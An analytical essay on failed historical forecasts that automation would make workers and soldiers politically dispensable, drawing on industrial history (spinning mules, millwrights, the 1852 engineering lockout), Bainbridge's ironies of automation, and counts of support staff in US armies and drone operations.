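# New human roles created by automation and the failed forecasts of political dispensability

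## The forecasts and the explanation for their failure

For about two centuries people have forecast that machines would free rulers and owners from needing ordinary workers and soldiers. Most of these forecasts concerned jobs, but there was also a political fear that owners who could run factories without workers, and governments that could win wars without mass armies, would no longer have to care much what those workers and soldiers wanted. On the whole this fear has not come true. Countries that mechanised their farms, factories and armies went on depending on large numbers of people. One explanation is that each machine created new work for operators, maintainers, suppliers and technicians, whose cooperation owners and governments then had to win. If that is right, the fear might still come true if a later machine could do the new work too. The obvious candidate is general-purpose AI,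 which can be used for many kinds of task, including ones its makers did not build it for.

### Dispensability and leverage

People are politically dispensable if their refusal to work, fight or obey would do little harm to those in power. The near opposite of dispensability is leverage, the ability to win concessions by withholding cooperation. Both are matters of degree, and we can gauge them by asking what would happen after a refusal. Dockers who strike while perishable cargo sits in the hold have leverage. They have very little if the port can hire replacements by the end of the week, even though they all had jobs when the strike began.

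Dispensability is therefore different from unemployment. An army at war might need a man who was unemployed in peacetime, while an employer might be able to replace a steadily employed cleaner within a day. Dispensability is also only loosely related to poverty. Coal miners were often poor, but their strikes could stop trains and darken cities, while a comfortable pensioner has almost no labour to withhold.

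The right to vote is also a separate matter. Conscripts who cannot vote can still refuse to march, which gives a government that needs them a reason to listen. People whose labour nobody needs may go on voting, but their influence then depends on officials, police and soldiers continuing to honour the count, and they have lost one way of putting pressure on a government that ignores it. The failure of a forecast of mass unemployment therefore does not settle whether people have become politically dispensable, since that can happen while employment is high.

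### Four forecasts

Leaving aside the military writers who expected small mechanised armies, four texts from the 25 years after the Second World War show how differently writers imagined people becoming politically dispensable.

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, Orwell argued that who held power would depend on how hard the bomb was to make. He thought that costly dominant weapons tend to produce despotism, while cheap and simple ones give ordinary people a chance. Craftsmen almost anywhere could make a musket, and he credited it with making the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle was cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence. Tanks, battleships and bombers favoured despotism. Orwell believed that only three or four countries could manage the industrial effort the bomb required, and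 he expected two or three super-states to agree tacitly never to use it on one another. They would keep it for use against people who could not retaliate, perhaps "robbing the exploited classes and peoples of all power to revolt". He mentioned the likelihood of everyone being blown to pieces within five years and the common expectation of a Soviet bomb within a few years, but he gave no date for this political order, which he feared might prove as stable as the slave empires of antiquity.

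Orwell predicted that people would lose any hope of resisting by force, not that their labour would be replaced. They would remain useful, because a slave empire lives off its slaves. His own evidence also implied that the bomb would require a large workforce, since it was as hard to produce as a battleship. But he treated the industrial plant behind the bomb purely as a concentration of state power, and did not ask what would happen if its workers stopped work.

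Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952) took up the economic fear, imagining that automation would destroy well-paid jobs for people of average skill and education. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Technology's Revenge*, Vonnegut looked thoroughly mistaken for the next twenty years, because the advanced economies were creating exactly that kind of job in great numbers. The writer Tom Wolfe announced that Americans could no longer use the word "proletarian" with a straight face. A novel does not have to date its predictions, so the absence of a collapse in good jobs over those two decades is only a loose test of this one. The boom is also only indirect evidence about dispensability, because workers with leverage would be expected to earn high wages, but employers can pay well for other reasons.

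The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the Detroit activist James Boggs, described three simultaneous upheavals, in weaponry, human rights and production. It called the last of these "cybernation", the combination of the computer with the self-regulating machine, and expected almost unlimited output from "systems of machines which will require little cooperation from human beings". Since most people got their income from a job, the committee reasoned, machines that took over production would leave people without the means to buy goods as well as without work, and a permanent jobless class would form despite the abundance.

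The committee declined to give an exact pace for the change, saying that no responsible observer would try, but its members were sure that it had begun. They dated the first visible upsurge to 1960 and noted that output per man-hour had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963. A durable machine could already cost as little as a third of the yearly wage bill of the worker it replaced. They attributed only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962 to private industry's own efforts. They predicted that if cybernation spread through the service industries, as many authorities expected, private employers would create no significant number of jobs in the years ahead. This is the most testable claim in the four texts, and it fared badly, because the boom in ordinary well-paid work that The Wilson Quarterly described still had most of a decade to run.

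The committee's political forecast was much more hopeful than its economic one. Its members worried about a "dehumanized community" emerging by default, and they wanted trade unions to organise the unemployed so that "these voiceless people" might recover a say. But they also proposed an unconditional right to an income, and they thought that people released from drudgery would have the time and security to become fuller citizens. They expected that most people could become economically unnecessary and politically stronger at once. Nat Hentoff, an American journalist writing about the young radicals of 1965, described a darker possibility, a paternalistic welfare society in which the masses kept no share in decisions. Drawing on the French thinker Jacques Ellul, he suggested that technicians in such a society might adjust people's thoughts until they believed themselves happy. A guaranteed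 income would end poverty there, but the masses would still be politically dispensable.

The American sociologist Sidney Willhelm forecast in *Who needs the Negro?* (1970) that automation would make Black Americans dispensable. He started from job losses that had already happened. According to *What's a Human Worth in a Workless World?*, a 1995 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, American manufacturing shed 1.6 million blue-collar jobs between 1953 and 1962, many of them in the unskilled grades where employers had concentrated Black workers. By 1964, Black unemployment was 12 per cent, against 5.9 per cent for whites. The piece also quotes Willhelm's central argument that automation was moving the Black American out of oppression and into uselessness, "not so much economically exploited as he is irrelevant". He argued that a white majority that no longer needed to exploit the minority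 would find it easier to disregard it. The quoted passage gives no date for this and ties its pace to that of automation.

James Boggs had made the economic part of the same argument in *The Negro and Cybernation* (1966). He argued that Black workers had got the jobs that white Americans would not do, and that cybernation was now eliminating those jobs.

Willhelm foresaw people no longer worth exploiting, which is close to the reverse of Orwell's forecast of exploited people who could not revolt. In a 1964 article that Hentoff quoted, Willhelm and his fellow sociologist Elwin Powell called the Black worker "merely a weathervane for the future" and expected many whites to become unnecessary in turn. The spread of this experience to everybody plainly did not happen on the schedule expected in the 1960s. It is harder to judge whether the narrower forecast about Black Americans came partly true,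 but the 1995 article argued that it had.

### The argument from new dependency

The committee and Willhelm both assumed, with little defense, that when a machine takes over a role, the people who filled it find no other role in which anyone needs them. According to the explanation for the failed forecasts, this assumption is wrong because automation creates new dependencies, which are needs for human work that exist because a machine replaced people somewhere else.

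1. Those in power bargain with people whose refusal would hurt them.
2. Machines that replace people in one role create other roles that the machines cannot fill.
3. The people in those roles are numerous enough, and hard enough to replace, to have leverage.
4. This, more than anything else, is why the forecasts of dispensability failed.

In James Joyce's *Ulysses*, Leopold Bloom watches a pointsman, who switches tram tracks by hand, and wonders why nobody invents an automatic device. He reflects that the pointsman would lose his job but another man would get one making the invention. Akst, in *Automation Anxiety*, thinks few people have understood this process as well as Joyce. Before the invention, the pointsman could stop the trams by refusing to work. Afterwards he cannot, but the tram company depends on the people who make and repair the automatic points, and it has to keep them content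 if they are hard to replace. But if one workshop supplied the points for a hundred tramways, many pointsmen would lose their leverage and only a few mechanics would gain any.

The forecasters accepted the premise about bargaining, or one very like it. Willhelm's reasoning depends on it, since he expected the majority to disregard a minority because it no longer needed them. Orwell held a version based on weapons, in which rulers have to reckon with people who own rifles. So the forecasts and the explanation differ mostly over premises further down the list. But Orwell's slave empires show that the premise needs a qualification. Ancient slaveholders depended heavily on slaves and seldom bargained with them, because using force was easier than making concessions. Being needed gives people leverage only where they can refuse, and where breaking their refusal would be harder than settling with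 them.

Many more people have held that machines create new work. On March 9, 1964, President Johnson asked Congress for a national commission on automation (Johnson, 1964, *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*). He assumed that technological progress creates new industries and jobs, even though some workers lose theirs. On March 22, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent him a memorandum arguing nearly the opposite. The commission reported in 1966. According to Akst, its members refused to blame technology for much of the country's unemployment, though they called it a major factor in displacing particular workers.

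The new work was easy to overlook at the time. In 1963, *Life* magazine published a photograph of an advanced machining tool, the Milwaukee-Matic, surrounded by the eighteen workers it could replace. The photograph left out the people who had to build, install and repair the 180 such machines then in use in the United States. Johnson wrote only that progress creates jobs. One can accept that and still doubt the argument's stronger premise, that progress creates jobs the machines cannot do themselves.

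Neither Johnson nor Akst claims that the new jobs bring leverage. The 1966 commission came closest to the third premise when it observed that employment was growing fastest in the occupations that demanded the most skill and education. Its members wondered whether technological progress might create a demand for highly educated people that the country could not yet meet. The premise requires workers who are both hard to replace and numerous. Workers in short supply are hard to replace, but the scarcer a skill is, the fewer people it protects. The commission also worried that the same progress might leave unskilled workers stranded. Akst makes a related point about Bloom's tramway, where the new job goes to someone other than the worker who lost the old one. At best, then, new dependencies keep a population from becoming dispensable by protecting some people in place of others.

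The last premise is about which cause mattered most, and it could be false even if the other three were true. Akst himself gives a different explanation, that the mid-century forecasts of joblessness failed because the forecasters assumed people would run out of things to want. The economist Robert Heilbroner expected total demand to hit a ceiling, whereas Herbert Simon, a pioneer in the study of automation who later won the Nobel Prize in Economics, expected people to find ways to spend more. If Simon was right, employers might have kept hiring because customers kept buying, even without any new kind of role. Akst's reason explains why jobs survived, but it would explain why leverage survived only if having a job also made people hard to do without.

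None of these writers puts all four premises together. The link between need and bargaining comes from the forecasters, the account of new work from Joyce, Johnson and Akst, and a hint about scarcity from the commission. The claim that these together produced political protection, and that this protection was the main reason the forecasts failed, is an inference.

The argument implies that if machines could fill both the old roles and the new ones, cheaply and reliably enough for owners and governments to depend on them, people would lose the protection that came from being needed in the new roles. They would still have other protections, such as the vote, the courts and mass protest, but these might be weaker once people were no longer needed.

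In 1964, James Boggs and the economist Robert Theobald came close to asserting the first half of that conditional. In a footnote to the committee's memorandum, they dissented from its plans for public works and new teaching posts because they expected machines to take new conventional jobs too. They drew no conclusion about lost leverage, and instead looked forward to new forms of "work" and "leisure" outside the labour market. Their co-signers still thought a large programme could employ tens of thousands of people in teaching and research during the transition. The two sides disagreed about whether new jobs would go to people or machines, and Boggs and Theobald were wrong about the machines of the 1960s.

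## How machines that replace workers create other work

Boggs and Theobald expected machines to take the new jobs too. This had begun in at least one trade long before 1964. By the 1840s, British employers were mechanising the work of the people who built their machines.

### Five kinds of new dependency

Somebody usually has to tend a new machine and deal with whatever it cannot handle. In a cotton mill, workers called piecers joined the threads that snapped on the spinning machines. In a chemical plant, an operator watches the controls and takes over if the process goes wrong.

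Machines also need repair, and early ones needed a lot. Burgess's *Technological Change and the 1852 Lock-Out in the British Engineering Industry* quotes the Victorian biographer Samuel Smiles on early nineteenth-century steam engines, which were so hard to get running that the owner would send for the foreman of the factory that had made the engine. The foreman "would almost live beside the engine for a month or more".

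The same engine needed miners to supply its coal, and it needed parts. Until Henry Maudslay perfected the screw-cutting lathe at the beginning of the century, each engineering firm made its own screws by hand to its own pattern, so the owner of a broken engine presumably had few places to get a spare part.

Building the machines also creates work. Britain had about 14,000 power looms in 1820 and an estimated 225,000 by the mid-1840s. By 1850 one maker of textile machinery, Hibbert and Platt of Oldham, employed more than 1,500 men.

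Some machines also produce information that people have to read and use. A plant computer can list the likely causes of a fault and the actions available, but an operator still has to choose an action and carry it out. The plant needs the operator for this only as long as the operator's judgement is useful. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that an operator who only follows the computer's instructions adds little, since the computer could trigger a more reliable device instead.

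Some of the jobs a machine creates meet a direct need. If the people doing them stopped work, the machine would sooner or later stop too, or nobody could use what it produced. Many other jobs appear only because a machine has made something cheaper. Power looms brought down the price of cotton cloth, and people bought so much more of it that the industry's output rose in value from about £29 million a year around 1820 to about £45 million in the mid-1830s. More cloth meant more work for the people who shipped, sold and sewed it. But cheap cloth could get a seamstress a job without making the mill owner depend on her. If she stopped work in 1835, the looms kept running, though they might have stopped if a loom mechanic did the same.

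The two effects are hard to separate in employment figures, because cheap cloth also increased demand for looms, and so for people to build and repair them. Economy-wide counts of new kinds of jobs tend to include both effects.

### Why people get the hard part

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote a paper mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She started from an observation by Bibby and colleagues (1975) that even highly automated systems, such as electric power networks, need people to supervise, adjust, maintain, expand and improve them. She explained why those people might matter more as the automation improves, and why they might also get worse at the job.

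*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) defines an irony, in Bainbridge's sense, as a solution that increases the problem. Designers who thought operators unreliable and inefficient tried to remove them, but could automate only the tasks they knew how to automate. This left the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" to which the designers might have given little thought. Usually the operator had to check that the automatic system was working, and either take over or call somebody more experienced when it was not.

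Operators who take over from an automatic controller need skills that fade without practice. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners overshot and had to keep correcting. An expert who has spent months watching the controller may have become a beginner again. Operators who controlled a process by hand would come in a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the current state of the plant, but someone responding to an alarm may have to act without it. Operators of automated plants also take over only when something has gone wrong, and the job then needs more skill than usual.

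Monitoring is no easier, because laboratory studies found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also compensate for a developing fault so well that nobody sees the trend until it is out of control. Bainbridge thought it particularly odd to install a computer because it made better decisions than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its decisions.

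The first generation of these systems relied on operators who had previously run the process by hand and had skills that their successors would never have a chance to learn. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant themselves for a short period in each shift, or giving them regular practice on simulators, although simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might need the greatest investment in training. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) revisited her list almost thirty years later in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, using case studies from three fields that relied on technology to identify where the ironies persisted.

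All this supports the premise that machines leave work for people, but it is little evidence of how much. Bainbridge's five-page paper was a review of other people's experiments. She asked whether operators could do the job, not how many a plant would employ, so her argument would hold even in a control room where three people had replaced three hundred.

She expected that automated systems would always have substantial human involvement, because automating some modes of operation would cost more than the product justified and the public would not accept dangerous systems without people in them. Cheaper automation or a more accepting public would weaken these reasons, since neither is a limit on what machines can do. In some cases she wanted no operator involved. A failure that develops within seconds, as one can in some nuclear reactors, needs a reliable automatic response, and she thought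 that where this was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

### The self-acting mule

In cotton spinning, a strike led to a machine, which created a new job with its own union.

A spinning mule drew out and twisted many threads at once, using a carriage that rolled out from the frame and back. By the 1790s water or steam could help drive it, but the spinner still had to move the carriage and wind the yarn by hand. Women and children had done most of the spinning before mechanisation, but mule spinning became men's work. *The Creation of a Gendered Division of Labor in Mule Spinning* attributes this mainly to the strength needed to work the larger mules, which more easily produced the finest and best-paid yarn.

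Parliament legalised trade unions in 1824. Francis Place, the chief architect of the law, expected unions to fall apart once legal oppression no longer united their members. Instead, strikes surged. When the mule spinners went on strike in 1824–5, factory owners hired the engineer Richard Roberts to build a spinning mule that could move its own carriage, and he patented one in 1825. Aurich and Dittmar (2023), in *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution*, give other examples of strikes that prompted mechanisation. A strike of wool carders in 1833 led to a wool-combing machine, and when boilermakers stopped work in 1837, the engineer William Fairbairn had their riveting done by machine.

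Aurich and Dittmar also tested whether this was a general pattern. They collected more than 500 reports of strikes from *The Times* between 1790 and 1849 and compared them with patents in the same industry and year. In textiles after 1824, each additional report was associated with about 4 per cent more patents. The relationship held after they controlled for wages and output, which makes it less likely that a boom caused both the strikes and the inventions. Newspaper reports are a rough measure of unrest, and the paper is a preliminary draft. But if the finding is right, new dependencies may not protect people indefinitely, because workers who use their leverage also give employers a reason to look for a machine.

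At the end of the nineteenth century, men known as minders were still in charge of Lancashire's mules. Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist and enthusiast for the factory system, had forecast in *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835) that the self-acting mule would subdue the spinners. He believed that every improvement in machinery tended either to do away with human labour or to make it cheaper, for instance "by substituting the industry of women and children for that of men", which implied that skilled male spinners had little future.

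This was partly because the old machines stayed in use for a surprisingly long time. According to *Cotton mule spinning after Richard Roberts* (2023), mills kept using hand mules for finer yarns, machine makers built them in considerable numbers until the 1860s, and a few were still running after 1900.

The self-acting mule also still needed workers to join broken threads, clean the machine and keep it in adjustment. The economic historian William Lazonick, in *Industrial Relations and Technical Change* (1979), argued that employers found it useful to keep an experienced minder in charge of the mules and the piecers who assisted him. Much of the minder's job was therefore supervision, which Roberts's invention had not automated.

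*Production Relations, Labor Productivity, and Choice of Technique* (Lazonick, 1981) refers to attempts by both employers and piecers to undermine this arrangement, all of which failed. The minders had good reason to defend it, since Lazonick's wage figures imply that in the 1890s a minder in Oldham earned about twice as much an hour as a "big piecer", the senior assistant.

By then the minders had a strong union, the Amalgamated Association of Operative Cotton Spinners, which negotiated over printed lists of piece rates. Lazonick thought that the union could impose its demands on employers, and that the minder-piecer system held back new technology well into the twentieth century. Procter and Toms (2000) disagree in *Growth, Profits and Technological Choice*. From company accounts, they concluded that employers gained more than the union did from the Brooklands agreement of 1893. The agreement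 ended a lock-out and limited wage changes to one a year, of no more than 5 per cent. Between 1896 and 1914, profits were better in cotton than in the rest of the economy, while cotton workers' real wages rose less than those of other workers. On this account, mill owners kept the old machines because they were profitable.

The two sides disagree about how much the minders' position was worth. Both accept that the minders still held it in 1914, almost ninety years after Roberts's first patent, so Ure was wrong about them.

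He was closer to the truth about textile workers in general. Aurich and Dittmar matched 1,663 patents to 38 textile jobs, 13 of which showed signs of union activity before 1824. After 1824 patenting increased in both groups, but much more in the 25 jobs without such signs. A patented invention can replace the workers in a job or make it worth hiring more of them, and few patents of the period make clear which. But pay in low-paid jobs caught up after 1824, which we would not expect if inventors had mostly been replacing unorganised workers. In cotton-factory jobs that had paid above the median before 1824, pay afterwards fell by more than 25 per cent relative to the rest.

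The new jobs were also worse paid. Those that first appear in the wage records after 1824 paid around 10 shillings a week, about half the average for older jobs in the 1820s, and many went to children and adolescents. Some may have existed earlier on a small scale without leaving a record, and no consistent figures survive for how many people did each job. Still, it is fairly clear that the machines created work and that employers gave much of it to people who found it harder to organise.

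A growing industry did not necessarily pay more. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, point out that the real wages of cotton weavers did not rise for decades, even as cotton textiles became one of the largest sectors of the British economy. But technical change did not always weaken workers. Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo, in *More Power to the People*, found that strikes became more common in Sweden after electricity arrived in the early twentieth century.

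### When machines take the new jobs

The Milwaukee-Matic in *Life*'s photograph was a numerically controlled machine tool. A programmer in an office worked out how to cut a piece of metal and put the instructions on punched tape, which the machine followed. David Noble, in *Forces of Production* (1984), argued that managers favoured this technology partly as a way to take control of the work from skilled machinists. They only partly succeeded. Tapes contained mistakes, cutting tools wore down and castings varied, so workshops still needed someone at the machine who knew how to cut metal. Numerical control created a new job in the office and left the machinist with the difficult cases, much as Bainbridge would have predicted.

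The history of the machinists' own trade is less encouraging. The first firms to build steam engines and textile machinery recruited millwrights, craftsmen who had worked on mills before the factory age. They shaped iron with their own chisels and files, and the quality of a machine depended on their skill. Fairbairn, who came to London as a young millwright in 1813, recalled that a good millwright could design his own work and use the lathe, the bench and the forge equally well. All millwrights earned seven shillings a day and their drink. Their trade societies let nobody work for less and limited the number of apprentices. A Manchester employer told Parliament in 1824 that he had stopped taking millwright apprentices because his men said there were enough.

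Millwrights are a strong example of workers who gained leverage from a new dependency. Other people's machines had created the demand for their work, and few others could do it. People in the workshops said "the men were masters" because employers gave way to them.

At first, a small industry built machines mostly by hand. From about 1830, power looms and then railways created more orders than the old workshops could meet. James Nasmyth, who owned a large engineering works near Manchester, remembered employers outbidding one another for skilled men as wages rose rapidly. The employers responded by buying self-acting machine tools, which could shape metal with much less help from a craftsman, and Nasmyth built a good business supplying them. According to the toolmaker Joseph Whitworth, the planing machine cut the cost of making a flat surface on cast iron from 12 shillings a square foot to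 a penny within about thirty years.

Employers could now hire less skilled workers. Nasmyth told a parliamentary inquiry in the 1860s that he used to have one boy to every four mechanics, and that his machines had let him reverse the ratio. He recruited labourers from the neighbourhood and found they soon became as good as he could wish. In 1841 a machine-maker in Salford said that the man who worked a planing machine was a labourer on 12 or 14 shillings a week, which a millwright on seven shillings a day would have earned in two days. Fairbairn, by then a large employer himself, wrote that the new factories needed men of general knowledge only in exceptional cases, as foremen or outdoor superintendents, and that the rest became "little more than attendants on the machines".

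Employment at the big firms still grew. Whitworth employed 172 men in 1844 and 636 ten years later. The millwrights, however, lost the advantage of being scarce. The planing machine replaced people who worked with chisels and files, and it also created a new job, planing, which is consistent with the premise that automation creates new roles. But a labourer could learn that job quickly, so the people who did it had far less bargaining power.

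As long as trade was good, skilled men could live with this. After a financial crisis in 1847, they had to compete for scarce work with cheaper, semi-skilled labour, while employers ran their expensive machine tools for as long as possible to recover the cost. In 1851 the engineers' society spent £4,000 supporting unemployed members, even though some London shops were working a lot of overtime. The local societies had by then merged into the Amalgamated Society of Engineers, which told its members in London and Lancashire to refuse piece-work and systematic overtime from 1 January 1852. Within ten days the employers had begun to lock them out.

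An incomplete newspaper list cited by Burgess names 14 firms in London and 36 in Lancashire that took part in the lockout. The Lancashire firms alone employed 10,350 men. They included Fairbairn, Nasmyth, Whitworth and Hibbert and Platt, and were generally larger and more mechanised than the firms that stayed out. The employers won that spring, although the union survived. Machines had made these workers indispensable, but less than forty years after Fairbairn arrived in London, the largest firms, at least, were able to shut them out.

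The railway companies' maintenance depots in Lancashire, which employed at least 2,200 men, did not join the lock-out. Burgess suggests that piece-work and continuous overtime may have been less common there because the men mainly did repairs. Planing machines were useful for making the same flat surface repeatedly, but they were not much help in finding out why a locomotive had stopped.

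## How armies that replaced soldiers came to need technicians and suppliers

The first tanks broke down constantly, and armies had to repair them far from any railway depot. Yet some of the officers who most admired tanks expected future armies to need far fewer people.

### Small armies in armoured vehicles

In the First World War, governments sent millions of men on foot against machine guns. J. F. C. Fuller, a British officer who helped plan the tank attack at Cambrai in 1917, argued in the 1920s that small professional armies in armoured vehicles could defeat mass armies of this kind. Basil Liddell Hart, a retired British captain, suggested turning the whole British army into a professional mechanised force, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

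Charles de Gaulle put forward a French version of the proposal in an April 1933 article, from which Revue Politique has published extracts. He thought the most dangerous route into France ran through Belgium and that Germany was training its forces for a sudden attack. He believed France would have no time to call up its reservists, so it needed professionals who were ready to move. He expanded the article into a book, *Vers l'armée de métier* ("Towards a professional army"), in May 1934. Historydraft's *De Gaulle wrote Vers l'Armée de Métier* puts his proposed elite force at 100,000 men and 3,000 tanks.

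De Gaulle wanted this force in addition to the conscript army, but France was already paying for the Maginot Line, its chain of border fortresses, and the losses of 1914–18 had left it with too few young men for both forces. Many politicians also thought a professional army went against the republican tradition of citizen soldiers. Most senior commanders opposed the plan too, and France did not adopt it.

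Germany built its tank divisions as part of a mass army. In March 1935, Hitler announced the return of conscription and plans for 36 divisions, about 500,000 men. Five years later, ten tank divisions led the invasion that defeated France in six weeks. Fuller and de Gaulle were right about what a small armoured force could do, but most of the German army still walked, with horses pulling its supplies. According to *The Other End of the Spear* (McGrath, 2007), Germany raised more than 200 divisions during the war, but apart from the tank divisions, only 13 had about as many vehicles as an ordinary American infantry division.

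The United States came closer to the fully motorised army the theorists had imagined, and that army needed more than six million people. Its leaders limited it to 89 divisions because they also wanted workers for industry and large numbers of airmen and logistics troops. By the end of the war, only about a fifth of the army's ground troops served in divisions. For every division of 13,800 soldiers, the ground forces had about 54,000 others, some of whom also fought, in separate artillery and tank units.

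### Westmoreland's automated battlefield

In October 1969 General William Westmoreland, the US Army's chief of staff and former commander of American forces in Vietnam, forecast that machines would reduce the need for soldiers by finding the enemy. He pointed out in *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future* that more than 140,000 troops had crowded into less than three miles of front at Waterloo. In Vietnam, a division with helicopters could cover hundreds of square miles, but the enemy was hard to find, and the army was using more and more of its infantry to search.

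Westmoreland expected ground sensors, radar and aircraft to take over the search for the enemy. Computers would combine their reports, and artillery and aircraft would hit the target within minutes. Armies had traditionally used large forces to pin an enemy down until they could destroy him. If commanders always knew where the enemy was and could hit him at once, they would have less need for such large forces. Westmoreland also expected the army to abolish many intermediate layers of its supply system and to support some units by air directly from the United States. He thought all this was no more than ten years away.

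The Texas Observer (1969), relaying a report in *The New York Times*, said there would be less need for foot soldiers as machines did more of the killing. Westmoreland was more cautious. He still wanted mobile troops to surround the enemy or drive him into the line of fire, and he saw a continuing need for skilled soldiers in combat and support. But he also said that machines were saving manpower on the battlefield as they were in factories.

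When Westmoreland spoke, the army had over 365,000 soldiers in Vietnam, and according to *Transition November 1968 December 1969*, men on foot still carried much of the burden. Ten years later, the US Army was about half as large because the country had left Vietnam and ended conscription, not because sensors had replaced the infantry. Much of the technology eventually arrived. A drone that can watch a road all day and then fire a missile is close to what he described, but it did not replace the people behind the front.

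### Counting the people who do not fight

McGrath, a historian at the US Army's Combat Studies Institute, tried to measure what share of an army fights. He used official lists of units in seven American deployments to sort the soldiers into four categories. Combat troops are those whose main job is to fight the enemy, including combat engineers and the crews of attack helicopters. Logistics troops handle supply, repairs, transport and medical care. Headquarters troops command and administer. Life-support troops run the camps, and their work ranges from construction to producing the base newspaper.

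McGrath counts even a mechanic in an infantry battalion as logistics. He counts military police as combat troops if they escort convoys, but not if they guard a military prison. The lists cannot show how often commanders borrowed riflemen for other jobs, so fewer people may have been fighting than his figures suggest.

The table combines logistics with life support, because older records seldom separate them.

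| US Army force | People | Combat | Logistics and life support | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1918 | 1,866,000 | 53% | 39% | 8% |
| Europe, 1945 | 2,157,000 | 39% | 45% | 16% |
| Korea, with bases in Japan, 1953 | 355,000 | 33% | 43% | 24% |
| Vietnam, 1968 | 324,000 | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Germany, 1974 | 187,000 | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 333,000 | 30% | 42% | 28% |
| Iraq, 2005, soldiers only | 135,000 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
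| Iraq, 2005, with contractors | 193,000 | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| Iraq, 2005, with contractors and bases in Kuwait | 223,000 | 25% | 57% | 18% |

The combat share fell by about half between 1918 and 2005. McGrath thinks the largest change came between the two world wars and attributes it to motorisation. There are several problems with using this decline as evidence that machines create work for people.

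The headquarters share doubled between 1918 and 1945, while the share in logistics and life support rose by only six points. If trucks and tanks had caused the change by needing fuel and repairs, we would expect the logistics share to have grown more. Much of the growth in headquarters came from how General Lesley McNair, who was in charge of organising the ground forces, chose to arrange them, and he might have arranged the same tanks differently. He kept divisions small and pooled many specialist units outside them, and the pooled units needed their own headquarters. These and the headquarters of separate battalions employed 145,000 people in Europe, or 42 per cent of all the headquarters troops there.

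The two expeditions also faced different conditions. In 1918 the Americans arrived in a part of France where their allies already had working supply lines, whereas in 1944 they had to land by assault and build their own.

There is also a problem with the 1918 figure. McGrath counted all 241,613 of the expedition's non-divisional engineers, about 13 per cent of the force, as combat troops, although he acknowledged that some of them maintained railways and belonged in logistics. If all of them belonged in logistics, the combat share in 1918 would have been about 40 per cent, almost the same as in 1945. The true share is probably between that and McGrath's figure, so the size of the largest shift in his data depends heavily on what these engineers were doing.

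Comparing two kinds of division in 1945 avoids most of these difficulties, because they belonged to the same army and fought in the same campaign. Logistics made up 14 per cent of an infantry division and 21 per cent of an armoured one, while combat roles made up 68 and 58 per cent respectively. A generation later, logistics made up 11 per cent of a light infantry division in Vietnam and 20 per cent of an armoured division in Germany. A division with more vehicles seems to need a larger share of its people to look after them.

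McGrath found about two support troops for every soldier who fought in the Vietnam War, not the ten that critics of the war often claimed.

### Contractors and cuts

By 2005 the share of soldiers with combat roles had risen to 40 per cent in Iraq, higher than at any time since 1918, but this figure leaves out the civilian contractors the army had hired to do jobs that soldiers had done in earlier wars. McGrath used an estimate of about 58,000 contractors, with around 30,000 in logistics and 28,000 in life support. Including them lowers the combat share to 28 per cent, and also including the 30,000 troops in Kuwait, most of whom were supporting the force in Iraq, lowers it to 25 per cent.

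The army still depended on drivers, cooks and mechanics, but more of them now worked for companies. Statistics that cover only people in uniform don't show this kind of change, and could make an army look as if it had automated work it had merely contracted out.

Congress had earlier tried to find out how much of this support the army could do without. In 1974 Senator Sam Nunn persuaded it to remove 18,000 non-combat positions from American forces in Europe, including 12,175 from the army. The army replaced them with combat positions, as Congress allowed. It raised its total number of divisions from 13½ to 16 without adding people, largely by moving some logistics and combat units into the reserves. Many senior officers thought this had cut support below the minimum, and in 1980 the army's chief of staff, Edward Meyer, called the force "hollow". He meant shortages of equipment and people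 and a lack of modernisation, so support was only part of his complaint.

Some of the cuts to headquarters seem to have been harmless. Headquarters accounted for 38 per cent of the army in Germany in 1974, but 28 per cent of the force that drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 1991. An army does not always need everyone who fills a role in it, and some of the growth in headquarters that McGrath recorded was probably unnecessary.

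### The people behind an unmanned aircraft

The Predator had no pilot on board, but keeping one of these aircraft in the air over a particular area around the clock took about 170 people. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the air force considered unmanned aircraft its most critical staffing problem.

Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems* cites a chart in the Board's report showing that one round-the-clock patrol generally required four aircraft, three near the war zone and one at home for training. It also required 76 people to maintain the aircraft and 52 analysts to go through the video and other information the aircraft collected. The pilots and sensor operators, who controlled the aircraft and their cameras from the ground, made up less than 15 per cent of the total staff, which would be 25 people at most.

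Others did jobs that the chart did not list separately. Clausen, in *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*, counted more than 30 air force occupations supporting the Predator and the larger Reaper. One was weather forecasting, which was needed because these aircraft can be more vulnerable to bad weather than fighters or airliners. The air force was then flying 60 patrols a day, which would have required about 10,200 people if each patrol needed 170.

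The Global Hawk, a larger surveillance aircraft that flies much higher, needed even more people. Time lists 108 maintainers and 96 analysts for one patrol. An air force spokesman quoted in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Apples and Oranges* put the total at about 260, including 160 imagery analysts. The two counts may date from different times or use different definitions of "analyst".

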